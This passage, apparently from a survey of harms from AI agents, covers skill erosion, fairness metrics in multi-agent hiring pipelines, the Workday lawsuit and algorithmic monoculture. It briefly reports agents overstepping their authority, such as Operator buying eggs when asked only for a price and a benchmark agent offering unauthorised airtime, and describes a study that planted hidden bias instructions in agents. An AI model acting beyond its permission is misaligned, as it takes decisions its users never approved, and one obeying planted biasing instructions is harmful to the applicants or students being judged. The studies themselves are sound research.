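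Researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. The model also labelled each scenario by whether the agent assisted a worker or replaced one. The researchers added 222 real incidents and 11 failures from a test of live agents, then developed a taxonomy with 15 categories. They also asked 45 workers in 10 roles to rate scenarios from their own jobs, and the average plausibility rating was 4.03 out of 5.

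Mistaken actions by agents were the largest category, at 30.6% of the generated scenarios. In 69% of these, the agent was assisting a person who might act on its error. The next largest category was "capability erosion", at 21.3%. Of these scenarios, 97% involved an assisting agent, and most described workers who stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. Scenarios in which agents replaced workers more often involved financial losses or failed operations.

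As La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge, these percentages describe what one model wrote, not how often the harms occur. The study gives good reasons to look for skill loss but cannot show that it happens. Each worker rated ten scenarios, and people in the same role rated the same ones, so the 450 ratings cover only about 100 of the 8,356 scenarios. The 97% figure is also close to true by definition, because a worker whom an agent has fully replaced is no longer there to lose the skill.

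The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which doctors look for growths called adenomas. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of 19 experienced doctors whose clinics had introduced AI to help find adenomas. The doctors found at least one in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. If the doctors had become less skilled, patients whose growths they missed would be harmed.

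Critics point out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas per examination also did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. In July 2026, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* described the field evidence as this one disputed study, the example of aviation, and some small or correlational findings. That list may already be out of date, because *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a newer prospective colonoscopy trial.

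*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills it requires. *Brainrot* (2026) reports on a study in which workers who had access to AI while learning new skills understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code than those without it. The effect was strongest when they used the AI passively. Developers need to read and debug code to review an agent's program, so weaker skills would make the shortcuts that reviewers already take more dangerous.

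Recruiters have described similar problems. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of how they use generative AI, one said, "I cannot do my job without ChatGPT." Another described a team that ranked candidates inappropriately after using AI-generated evaluation criteria it had not reviewed. This harms applicants, who may never learn why they were not chosen. The team may have lost the skill to review the criteria, but it could just as easily have been in a hurry.

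*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a study that could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would introduce an automated checking tool to teams in random order, plant errors in their work, and measure how well people found the errors on their own. If the tool erodes skill, teams that have had it longer should do worse. Giving randomly chosen teams extra training would test whether practice prevents the decline. The paper notes that an aviation regulator encouraged pilots to practise without measuring the results, whereas rules for nuclear reactors require both practice and periodic tests. Companies that rely on staff to check agents would do better to follow the reactor rules.

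### Simulated offices and field evidence

Simulated offices let researchers repeat the same workday and change one thing at a time. A real television station could not repeat an afternoon three times to see how an agent writes to the same advertiser under different conditions. Without this control, Luo and colleagues could not have separated the effect of a supervisor from that of the task.

The people who did the workdays in CoworkerBench rated them 3.8 out of 5 for realism on average. They also explained 286 of the checks they had missed, and said they would have met, or probably met, 204 of these in their own jobs. They may have overestimated themselves, but their answers suggest that the fast clock and the unfamiliar company caused many of their failures. The average agent could therefore be worse at discretion than an experienced employee, even though it scored about the same as the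 people who did the workdays.

The simulated colleagues may be more patient or cooperative than real ones. Each CoworkerBench task also lasts only one day, which is too short to show how a team gradually stops questioning its software, as the recruiting director described, or how a doctor loses a skill over months. Field studies can show such changes, but the available ones are small and mostly concern other kinds of AI. The die-roll experiments fall in between, since they involved real people and real money, but only a few cents and no customer or manager.

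The evidence is strongest for agents overstepping their authority, because this has appeared in both settings. Operator bought eggs when its user had asked only for a price, and the agent in CoworkerBench offered airtime it had no authority to offer. We don't know how often this happens in ordinary use. Barres and colleagues selected tasks that models had failed, and Luo and colleagues built a threat into every task, so neither failure rate can be used to predict how often agents will fail in ordinary use.

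The rates also change quickly. On CoworkerBench, the best model from April 2026 passed about 20% of the tasks on a single attempt, and the best from November passed 68%. Stronger models left much less work undone, but overstepping and leaking fell more slowly. A company can get a better estimate for its own agent by testing it repeatedly on copies of past workdays, under its own approval rules, before giving it access to real customers.

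## Measuring discrimination when several agents or steps make a decision

A company that tests an agent on copies of past workdays can use the same runs to check for discrimination. The check is harder when several agents share the work. Suppose a retailer has five agents handle job applications by searching for candidates, reading CVs, scoring them, writing summaries and booking interviews. An applicant who hears nothing back cannot tell which agent dropped the application, and each agent may look almost fair when the retailer tests it alone.

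### Four group fairness metrics

Group fairness metrics are easiest to compare on a single invented example, in which the retailer's agents screen 200 men and 200 women and half of each group is qualified for the job.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and passed | 80 | 65 |
| Qualified but rejected | 20 | 35 |
| Unqualified but passed | 20 | 5 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 80 | 95 |

The *selection-rate ratio* divides the share of one group that passes by the share of the other group that passes.

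$$\text{Selection-rate ratio} = \frac{\text{rate}_{\text{women}}}{\text{rate}_{\text{men}}} = \frac{70/200}{100/200} = 0.70$$

As a rule of thumb, American federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as evidence of adverse impact, in which a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. An employer can still defend the practice by showing that the job requires it.

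The *accuracy difference* compares how often the process is right about each group.

$$\Delta\text{ACC} = |\text{ACC}_{\text{men}} - \text{ACC}_{\text{women}}| = |160/200 - 160/200| = 0$$

The agents are perfectly fair by this measure, although they reject 35 qualified women and only 20 qualified men. Their mistakes about men more often involve accepting someone unqualified.

The *true-positive-rate difference* looks only at qualified people and compares the share of them who pass.

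$$\Delta\text{TPR} = |\text{TPR}_{\text{men}} - \text{TPR}_{\text{women}}| = |80/100 - 65/100| = 0.15$$

*Equalised odds*, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016, requires both groups to have equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates. Equal false-positive rates mean that unqualified people in both groups pass equally often. Here the false-positive rates are 0.20 for men and 0.05 for women, another gap of 0.15. Some researchers add the two gaps, which gives 0.30, and others report the larger one.

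$$\Delta\text{EO} = \Delta\text{TPR} + \Delta\text{FPR} \quad \text{or} \quad \max(\Delta\text{TPR}, \Delta\text{FPR})$$

The retailer can calculate the selection-rate ratio from its own records if it knows each applicant's group. To calculate the other three metrics, it must also know who was qualified, but employers rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

The metrics can also conflict. In 2017, Alexandra Chouldechova pointed out a relationship between a group's error rates, the share *p* of the group that is qualified, and precision (PPV), the share of those passed who are qualified.

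$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

If 30% of one group and 10% of another are qualified, an imperfect process with the same precision and true-positive rate for both groups must have a false-positive rate almost four times as high in the first group. Whoever runs the process has to decide which gap matters most.

### How small gaps accumulate

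Suppose that at each of the retailer's five steps, 90% of group A and 95% of group B go through.

| Steps completed | Group A remaining | Group B remaining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 95.0% | 0.95 |
| 3 | 72.9% | 85.7% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 65.6% | 81.5% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 59.0% | 77.4% | 0.76 |

The ratio at each step is far above the four-fifths guideline, but the ratio for the whole process is below it. Each step also rejects people from group A twice as often as people from group B, which is a larger disparity than a ratio of 0.95 suggests.

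The final ratio is exactly the product of the step ratios if the retailer measures each step on the people who reach it. If it instead tests each agent separately on the full set of applicants, it needs to know whether the agents reject the same people. Five copies of one model might all reject the same 10% of group A and the same 5% of group B, and the final ratio would be 0.95. If the agents' mistakes were unrelated, the ratio would be the 0.76 in the table. The retailer can distinguish these cases only by comparing the agents' results applicant by applicant.

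A test of the whole process is also more likely to detect discrimination than a test of a single step. With 200 applicants from each group, the gap at the first step is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap after five steps is 18 points, with a margin of error of about 9.

Researchers described this problem well before language-model agents. In 2017, Amanda Bower and colleagues showed in *Fair Pipelines* that a hiring process can be unfair to qualified people even if the interview and hiring decisions each meet a fairness standard that allows a small gap between groups. In 2018, Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that fair components do not always make a fair system, and that components that look unfair can sometimes be combined into a fair one.

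Under American employment law, at least, a good final ratio doesn't excuse a bad ratio at one step. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court still allowed the Black candidates who had failed the test to sue, because the law protects individuals as well as groups. The retailer therefore needs to measure each step as well as the whole process.

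### Bias in debates between models

The retailer's agents work one after another. In other multi-agent systems, several models discuss a case until they agree, and the result is harder to calculate because each model can change the others' answers. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 such systems, each made of three different language models.

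Twelve systems used the Adult Income data, from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Eight used records from a German bank to predict whether a customer was a high credit risk. In each system, three agents read a short description of the person that included their gender, then debated in one of two formats. In the "memory" format, agents saw what the others had said and suggested refinements. In "collective refinement", each agent wrote its own draft before seeing the others'. The debate ended when all three agents agreed. If they hadn't agreed after five rounds, the last agent's answer was used.

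Madigan and colleagues then compared each system with the same models working alone. They highlight three systems from the income task. The figures are differences in accuracy between predictions for men and predictions for women.

| Models | Each model alone | Memory | Collective refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
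| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

Madigan and colleagues conclude that a system's bias cannot be predicted from its parts, because one system had a larger gap than any of its models and another had a smaller one.

Across all the systems, debate usually reduced the differences in accuracy and true-positive rate but increased the difference in precision. At the median, the accuracy difference fell by 3% on the income data and 8% on the credit data, the true-positive-rate difference fell by 80% on both, and the precision difference rose by 6% and 10%, respectively. Some systems did much worse. At the 95th percentile, the accuracy difference was 38% higher than a single model's on the income data and 45% higher on the credit data. At the 99th percentile, it had more than doubled on both.

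Madigan and colleagues also warn that debate can multiply bias by up to ten. That figure is high largely because some starting values are tiny. Grok 4 alone had a gap in precision of only 0.023 between men and women, and the debate system that included it had a gap of 0.256, about eleven times as large. But Claude Sonnet 4, which was in the same system, had a gap of 0.277 on its own, slightly larger than the system's.

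### What a sample of 488 people can show

The income tests used 488 people, or 1% of the data. If the sample resembles the full data, it contains about 326 men and 162 women. With groups of this size and a model that is right about 80% of the time, an accuracy difference of 0.109 has a margin of error of about 0.07. The true gap could be from 0.04 to 0.18, a range that includes every figure in the table.

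This margin overstates the uncertainty about the *change* from one model to a debate, because both judged the same people. If the sample contains many women whose incomes are hard to guess, both will do badly on them. A paired comparison removes this shared effect by comparing the two results for each person. For each group, the number of mistakes the debate introduced is subtracted from the number it corrected.

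$$\text{Change in gap} = \frac{\text{net corrections among women}}{162} - \frac{\text{net corrections among men}}{326}$$

The formula applies where accuracy is higher for women, as it tends to be in this data. If the debate was right and the single model wrong, or the reverse, for 5% of people, the margin of error for the change in the gap would be about 0.04. The first system's gap rose by at most 0.028. Its rise from 0.115 to 0.133 would occur if the debate got three more women right and changed nothing else.

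A large accuracy difference between men and women does not show that women are worse off, because the metric ignores which group has the higher accuracy. In the full data, about 30% of the men and 11% of the women earned more than 50,000 dollars. A program that predicted that nobody earned more than that would be right about 70% of the men and 89% of the women, so it would have an accuracy difference of 0.19 without considering gender at all.

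The true-positive rates are even less certain. A sample of this size would include only about 18 women with high incomes, so changing the answer for one of them would move the women's rate by more than 0.05.

The debating agents also had to explain their answers, whereas models working alone were told not to give their reasoning. Some of the difference may therefore come from writing out reasons, which a single model could also do. A better test would ask the single models for reasons and repeat each debate several times, although Madigan and colleagues say that repeating the simulations is expensive. It would also use ten times as many people, which would cut the margin of error to about a third.

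Their evidence for unpredictable bias is therefore weak. Their advice to test the whole system is still sound, because the arithmetic of the five hiring steps supports it even without any debate between models.

### Planted bias and negotiation

Researchers can also study how bias spreads by introducing it deliberately. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents predict which students would pass a course, using records of 395 mathematics students and 649 students of Portuguese. They added hidden instructions telling agents to favour male or female students in borderline cases.

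Favor Bias Strength compares predictions before and after a hidden instruction to favour one group. It adds the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. Suppose an instruction to favour women lowers their predicted failure rate from 30% to 20% and raises men's from 35% to 40%. The score is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. The score doesn't include any gap that existed before the instruction.

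The most complex system had three language-model agents and a conventional statistical predictor. One agent described patterns in the data and another predicted each student's result. If that prediction agreed with the statistical predictor's, the system used the statistical prediction. Otherwise, a judge agent decided. When only the predicting agent was biased towards women, the average effect was 74% smaller than in a simpler system without a statistical predictor or judge.

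The protection weakened when all three agents received the instruction. The biased predictor disagreed with the statistics more often, so more cases went to a judge that was also biased. Wu and colleagues write that the combined effect can exceed the sum of the separate effects. The table adds up their results for the mathematics students when agents were instructed to favour women.

| Model | Sum of the effects of biasing each agent alone | Effect of biasing all three |
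|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |

The combined effect clearly exceeds the sum of the separate effects only for Gemini 3, and it is smaller than the sum for three of the five models. For every model, biasing all three agents had a larger effect than biasing any single agent, though some of these differences are within the margin of error. The experiment shows what a malicious or careless instruction could do, but it provides little evidence about bias that models learn from training data.

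A fair agent might also restrain a biased one. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) simulated 600 negotiations over scarce hospital resources, such as intensive-care beds and nursing hours, for groups of eight patients. One agent followed an ethical theory set out in documents it could consult. Its partner had no special instructions in half of the negotiations, and in the other half put patients' demographic traits ahead of their medical needs. After three rounds, each agent submitted a final allocation.

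One score measures the share of needs met for the worst-off patient. An agent following the philosopher John Rawls, who held that institutions should do the best they can for the worst-off, scored 0.668 with a neutral partner and 0.593 with a biased one. The biased partner scored 0.061, meaning that its worst-off patient had almost no needs met. Biased agents did better when paired with fair agents that followed some other theories, scoring up to 0.503 with one that gave extra weight to disadvantaged patients.

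Chaki and colleagues describe fairness as emerging from negotiation. But the two agents ended with different allocations, so a hospital would still need a rule for choosing between them. If that rule favoured the biased agent, the fair one would have achieved little. The scoring is also generous, because it counts a need as met if the patient receives any amount of the resource, even one hour of nursing.

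### Paired-application tests

Group metrics compare different people, who may differ in experience, education or luck. A paired-application test avoids this problem by sending two applications that are the same except for a sign of group membership, usually a name. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent almost 5,000 fictitious CVs with randomly assigned names in response to about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Employers replied to 9.7% of CVs with names common among white Americans and 6.5% of those with names common among Black Americans.

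The method suits agents because a company can run thousands of pairs on a copy of its system without wasting a recruiter's time. The evidence comes from pairs with different outcomes. Suppose the retailer runs 1,000 pairs, and only the man's version gets an interview in 60 of them, while only the woman's does in 30. Women's success rate is then 3 percentage points lower, with a margin of error of about 2 points. If the retailer had instead compared 1,000 men with 1,000 unrelated women, and half of the applicants had succeeded, the margin would have been more than 4 points, and the same gap could have been due to chance.

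An agent with a memory may recognise the second application as a copy, so the retailer should clear its memory before submitting each version. An agent that searches the web will find nothing about an invented person, which could lower both scores. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so the retailer should submit some pairs of identical applications to see how often the outcomes differ anyway. It can find the source of a gap by revealing the name to only one agent at a time.

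*MALIBU Benchmark* (Mirza, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a panel of agents that discussed and scored written answers to tasks such as planning a client's fitness training. The panel scored the same answer several times, labelled as the work of a woman, a man, or a member of a particular racial or religious group. As judges, both GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 gave answers higher scores when they were labelled as a woman's than when they were labelled as a man's. Answers attributed to atheists scored worst for accuracy.

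The bias also depended on the format. When GPT-4o mini judged two labelled answers side by side, it chose between the groups almost evenly, so a company that tested only direct comparisons could miss a bias that appears when its agents score applicants one at a time. Mirza and colleagues did not compare the panel with a single judge, so their results cannot show whether discussion reduced or increased the bias. Both models are also old now.

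A paired test can miss discrimination caused by a rule that applies to everyone. If an agent rejects everyone with a gap in their employment history, it will reject both versions of a CV that has one. The test will show no difference, even if the rule excludes far more women than men or far more people who have been ill. Only a comparison of real applicants, or a test that varies the gap itself, would reveal the problem.

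### Mobley v. Workday

These measurements are central to the best-known lawsuit over AI in hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. Dayton's BIN 1340 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) that Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools and was rejected every time. Some rejections allegedly came within hours. His CV names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race.

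Screening software is not always an AI agent. One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares a CV with a job posting, and software that does only this doesn't pursue a goal through several steps or use tools. In the case, "agent" has its legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. The dispute is relevant to AI agents because an employer that buys one also shares the decision with a vendor.

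Workday says that it is a software vendor and that the employers, not Workday, made the decisions at issue. It made this argument in court filings of 10 November 2026, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also says that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday adds that its technology considers only job qualifications, in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

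The plaintiffs argue that Workday's design brings bias into every employer's hiring process. They say Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which Workday disputes. Judge Lin has not accepted that Workday's role ends with supplying a tool. She wrote that a low score from Workday could count as a recommendation not to hire, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. She rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the plaintiffs argue disparate impact, which requires no proof of intent.

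In May 2025, the judge gave preliminary approval for people over 40 to join the age claim as a group. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that she treated the use of Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy", even though its effects might vary between employers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, explains that the standard at this stage is low and that the court examines the evidence more closely later. More than 15,000 people have joined the claim.

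In June 2026, Judge Lin also allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software screens out disabled people by using signs of disability such as gaps in employment. In September, the plaintiffs asked her to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. In November, Workday opposed that request and asked her to break up the age group. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

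The filings show how hard it is to measure discrimination in a hiring process that two organisations share. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the age claim. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it. Analysts need applicants' ages to calculate a selection-rate ratio for older applicants, and a record of which features were on to separate the effect of Workday's score from that of the recruiter who read it.

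According to Bot Mutiny, Workday notes that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at almost 500 that had not. This is weak evidence, because people who joined a lawsuit over rejections would mostly report rejections from both kinds of employer. Comparing the success rates of older and younger applicants at the same employer before and after it enabled the feature would be more informative.

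Workday says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. But Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that a judge ruled the company's bias-testing data protected by attorney-client privilege, so the plaintiffs cannot check the results. An employer buying an agent could avoid this problem with a contract that requires the vendor to share test results and record every score. The employer would have to keep its own record of what recruiters did with those scores.

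### Context and power

Critics of group metrics object that these metrics leave out most of what makes a decision unjust. Selbst and colleagues' formalism trap is one version of this objection. The retailer in the opening example could raise its selection-rate ratio from 0.70 to 1.00 by rejecting 30 more men, without interviewing any more women. It could also meet every metric while relying on a test unrelated to the job. The studies of debating and biased agents also reduce gender to two categories.

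The objection about power is more serious, because employers and vendors usually choose the metric, hold the data and decide whether to publish the result. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta lawsuit highlights issues on discriminatory AI tools* (2026) describes a case in which 26 workers say that Meta used discriminatory AI to choose whom to lay off. The judge refused to block the terminations, observing that "they were not in the rooms where it happened." The workers had also agreed to settle disputes in private arbitration, so evidence of bias in one case may never reach anyone else. Public agencies may not make up for this. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the US employment-discrimination agency supported Mobley early in the case, but that in April 2025 President Trump ordered it and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact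 in civil rights enforcement.

For these reasons, a favourable number should not be accepted as proof of fairness, but measuring outcomes across groups is still worthwhile. One rejected applicant can seldom tell discrimination from bad luck, because any single rejection has a plausible explanation. The pattern appears only when somebody compares many applicants. Group metrics also matter most to people who cannot prove what an employer or vendor intended. Judge Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination against Workday, so Mobley's case now depends on showing a difference between groups. The plaintiffs lack the applicants' ages and a record of who was scored, and a law could require employers and vendors to keep both.

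## Unequal agents and harms that build up across society

An employer can look for discrimination by comparing its own applicants, but some harms don't show up in any one organisation's records. An agent can work properly and still sell a used bicycle for less than another agent would have got, and a landlord can accept pricing advice without obviously wronging anyone. Chan and colleagues call a harm *systemic* if it is embedded throughout society and *delayed* if its cause takes time to have an effect. They warn that low-stakes decisions can cause both kinds of harm, because small losses add up and are hard to reverse.

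### Who gets which agent

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) studies the gaps in power and outcomes that arise when some people have more or better agents than others. It divides agentic inequality into three dimensions. A tenant's dispute with a property company over a deposit can illustrate them.

*Availability* is whether the tenant can use an agent at all. Someone has to sell one in the tenant's country, and the tenant must be able to afford it, understand its language and know how to use it. Even with access to a good model, the tenant needs a scaffold that lets the model act.

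*Quality* covers reasoning, speed, reliability, access to tools, and disposition, such as how hard the agent bargains. The company's agent might search a private database of past rulings that the tenant's agent cannot open.

*Quantity* is how many agents each side can run. The company could try several lines of argument or fight a hundred tenants at once. Extra agents add less when they are all alike.

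Wealthy people have always been able to hire better lawyers, but Sharp and colleagues argue that agents differ from earlier technologies because running many of them is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool, and agents compete with one another directly. Their paper mainly presents a framework, and they say researchers have barely measured automated negotiation.

### Project Deal

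One of the few measurements comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial in which agents traded employees' belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, each with a $100 budget, about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without consulting anyone.

Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants didn't know what distinguished the runs or which one was real. The real run was one of the two that used only Opus, and Anthropic honoured its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

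| Outcome | Estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher, but this could be due to chance |

The average price was $20.05, so the price differences were about 12% or 13%. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Participants who told their agents to bargain aggressively gained no clear advantage.

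People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants gave an average of 4.05 to deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 to those made by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

Twenty-eight people are too few to settle whether participants could tell the difference. If 60% of people preferred the Opus result, a sample of this size would usually fail to show it. The right price for a colleague's old bicycle is also hard to know, whereas someone selling a car could look it up.

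Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, the participants' habits are unlikely to explain the gap. But they were volunteers from one company, dealing with colleagues and spending money their employer had given them. The price estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they may overstate the effect if Opus agents found better opportunities. The company sells both models, so it benefits if customers conclude that the more expensive one pays for itself. A contest between a retailer's specialised agent and a shopper's free one could produce a larger gap, but this trial cannot show how large.

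### Personal agents and the power of platforms

A weak agent may still be much better than none. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that personal agents could take power from the platforms that now set the terms of most online activity. An agent could compare prices across shops, contest an unfair charge or move its user to a different service. It could also find other customers with the same complaint, which would help with small, widespread losses. These often persist because no single customer has lost enough to justify the effort of objecting.

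Platforms can prevent much of this by blocking agents. Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times all restrict automated access in their terms of service. Amazon has also sued Perplexity, which makes an AI browser. According to Pattison and colleagues, the preliminary injunction in that case points towards a rule that an agent needs permission from the platform as well as from its user. They propose instead that anyone entitled to use a service could normally use it through an agent, and that a platform could restrict the agent only to prevent a concrete harm, by the least restrictive means. Platforms do face some concrete harms, such as heavy automated traffic and criminals who pose as users.

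The argument is convincing in the case of a customer with a grievance, but it depends on who supplies the agent. Three companies supply the models behind nearly all prominent agents. If a supplier took commission from the shops its agent recommended, the user would have swapped one powerful platform for another. Sharp and colleagues add that cloud providers, software platforms and banks can also decide what an agent can access.

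### Rejected by everyone

Agents could cause a different problem by being too similar. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field of identical crops.

Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If they decide independently, the share of people rejected by all ten is

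$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024} \approx 0.1\%$$

If all ten employers use the same agent with the same instructions and pass mark, half of the applicants pass all ten screenings and the other half pass none. Applicants still pass five screenings on average. Each employer's rejection rate is the same as before, and its group fairness metrics could be too, so no employer could discover the problem from its own records.

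*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this effect by dividing the observed share of people whom every decision-maker rejects by the share expected if the decisions were independent.

$$H = \frac{\text{observed share rejected by everyone}}{\text{share expected if decisions were independent}}$$

A value of 1 means the decisions are no more alike than chance would make them. In the example, *H* is 0.5 divided by 1/1024, or 512. In the experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Systems built on the same general-purpose model gave mixed results, depending on how developers had adapted it.

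*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on how they played online games. Its models were not agents, but they screened the same people for many employers. On average, the models recommended against 41.8% of applications.

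Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% failed all four screenings. Independent decisions at the average rejection rate would have produced about 3%. Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten, 4% failed every time, which is only about 20 people. The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them, but those who applied to a realistic range of jobs would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing them all below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

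Some of this agreement may be legitimate, because independent recruiters would also tend to reject the same unsuitable people. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of how good the applicants were. They compared their results with an earlier study in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that study followed the pattern expected from independent decisions, but the researchers had made the CVs equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree about them.

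Language models also produce similar outputs, even when different companies make them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the choices had been independent. Using models from different suppliers therefore only partly protects applicants from being rejected everywhere.

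Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for the source of this agreement. They had ten models from different companies choose which of two candidates to interview for jobs in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, the later stage of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions. The share of candidates whom all ten models rejected was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after.

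Post-training also made the models better at matching candidates' skills to the job, which would explain some of the increase. Better matching cannot explain the differences between groups, because the researchers gave the same profile different names and graduation dates to suggest race, gender and age. The share rejected by all ten models ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the groups, mainly because the models disfavoured older candidates. The models were small enough to run on one graphics processor, so the figures may not hold for the strongest models.

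### Whether employers lose too

Accepting these risks to applicants may not get employers better hires. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a shared algorithm can make hires worse even when it is more accurate than each employer's own recruiters. In their model, two firms rank the same candidates, and then, in random order, each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available.

In a small example, three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to any firm. A firm's own recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time. A vendor's algorithm does so 60% of the time but gives every customer the same ranking. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire under a standard model of ranking errors. In this model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor (0.50 for the recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm).

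| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

Whatever its rival does, a firm gets better hires with the algorithm, so both firms adopt it. Each then averages 2.236, which is less than the 2.241 they had when both relied on recruiters. The loss falls on the firm that chooses second. If both firms use one ranking, that firm has to take the ranking's second choice. A fresh ranking might have spotted a better candidate whom the first firm had overlooked. For two equally accurate rankings, the second firm's expected gain from using its own is

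$$E\left[(\pi_1-\pi_2)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\pi_1\neq\sigma_1\}\right]$$

where π₁ and π₂ are the values of the first and second candidates in one ranking and σ₁ is the value of the first candidate in the other. The indicator **1** equals 1 when the two rankings disagree about who is best and 0 when they agree, so independence helps only when they disagree.

The loss in this example is about a quarter of 1%, and a much more accurate algorithm would improve both firms' hires. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. The case against shared algorithms therefore depends more on how they affect the people rejected.

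*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions that part of the case as well. If each firm hires its favourite from the people who remain, a candidate rejected by one firm may be the next firm's first choice. Ten firms with one vacancy each will hire ten people, however similar their rankings are. This reply works when firms keep going down the list until they have filled their jobs, but not when software applies a fixed pass mark, as pymetrics did, because someone below the mark stays below it however many others have found work.

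### A fair-looking loan that lowers credit scores

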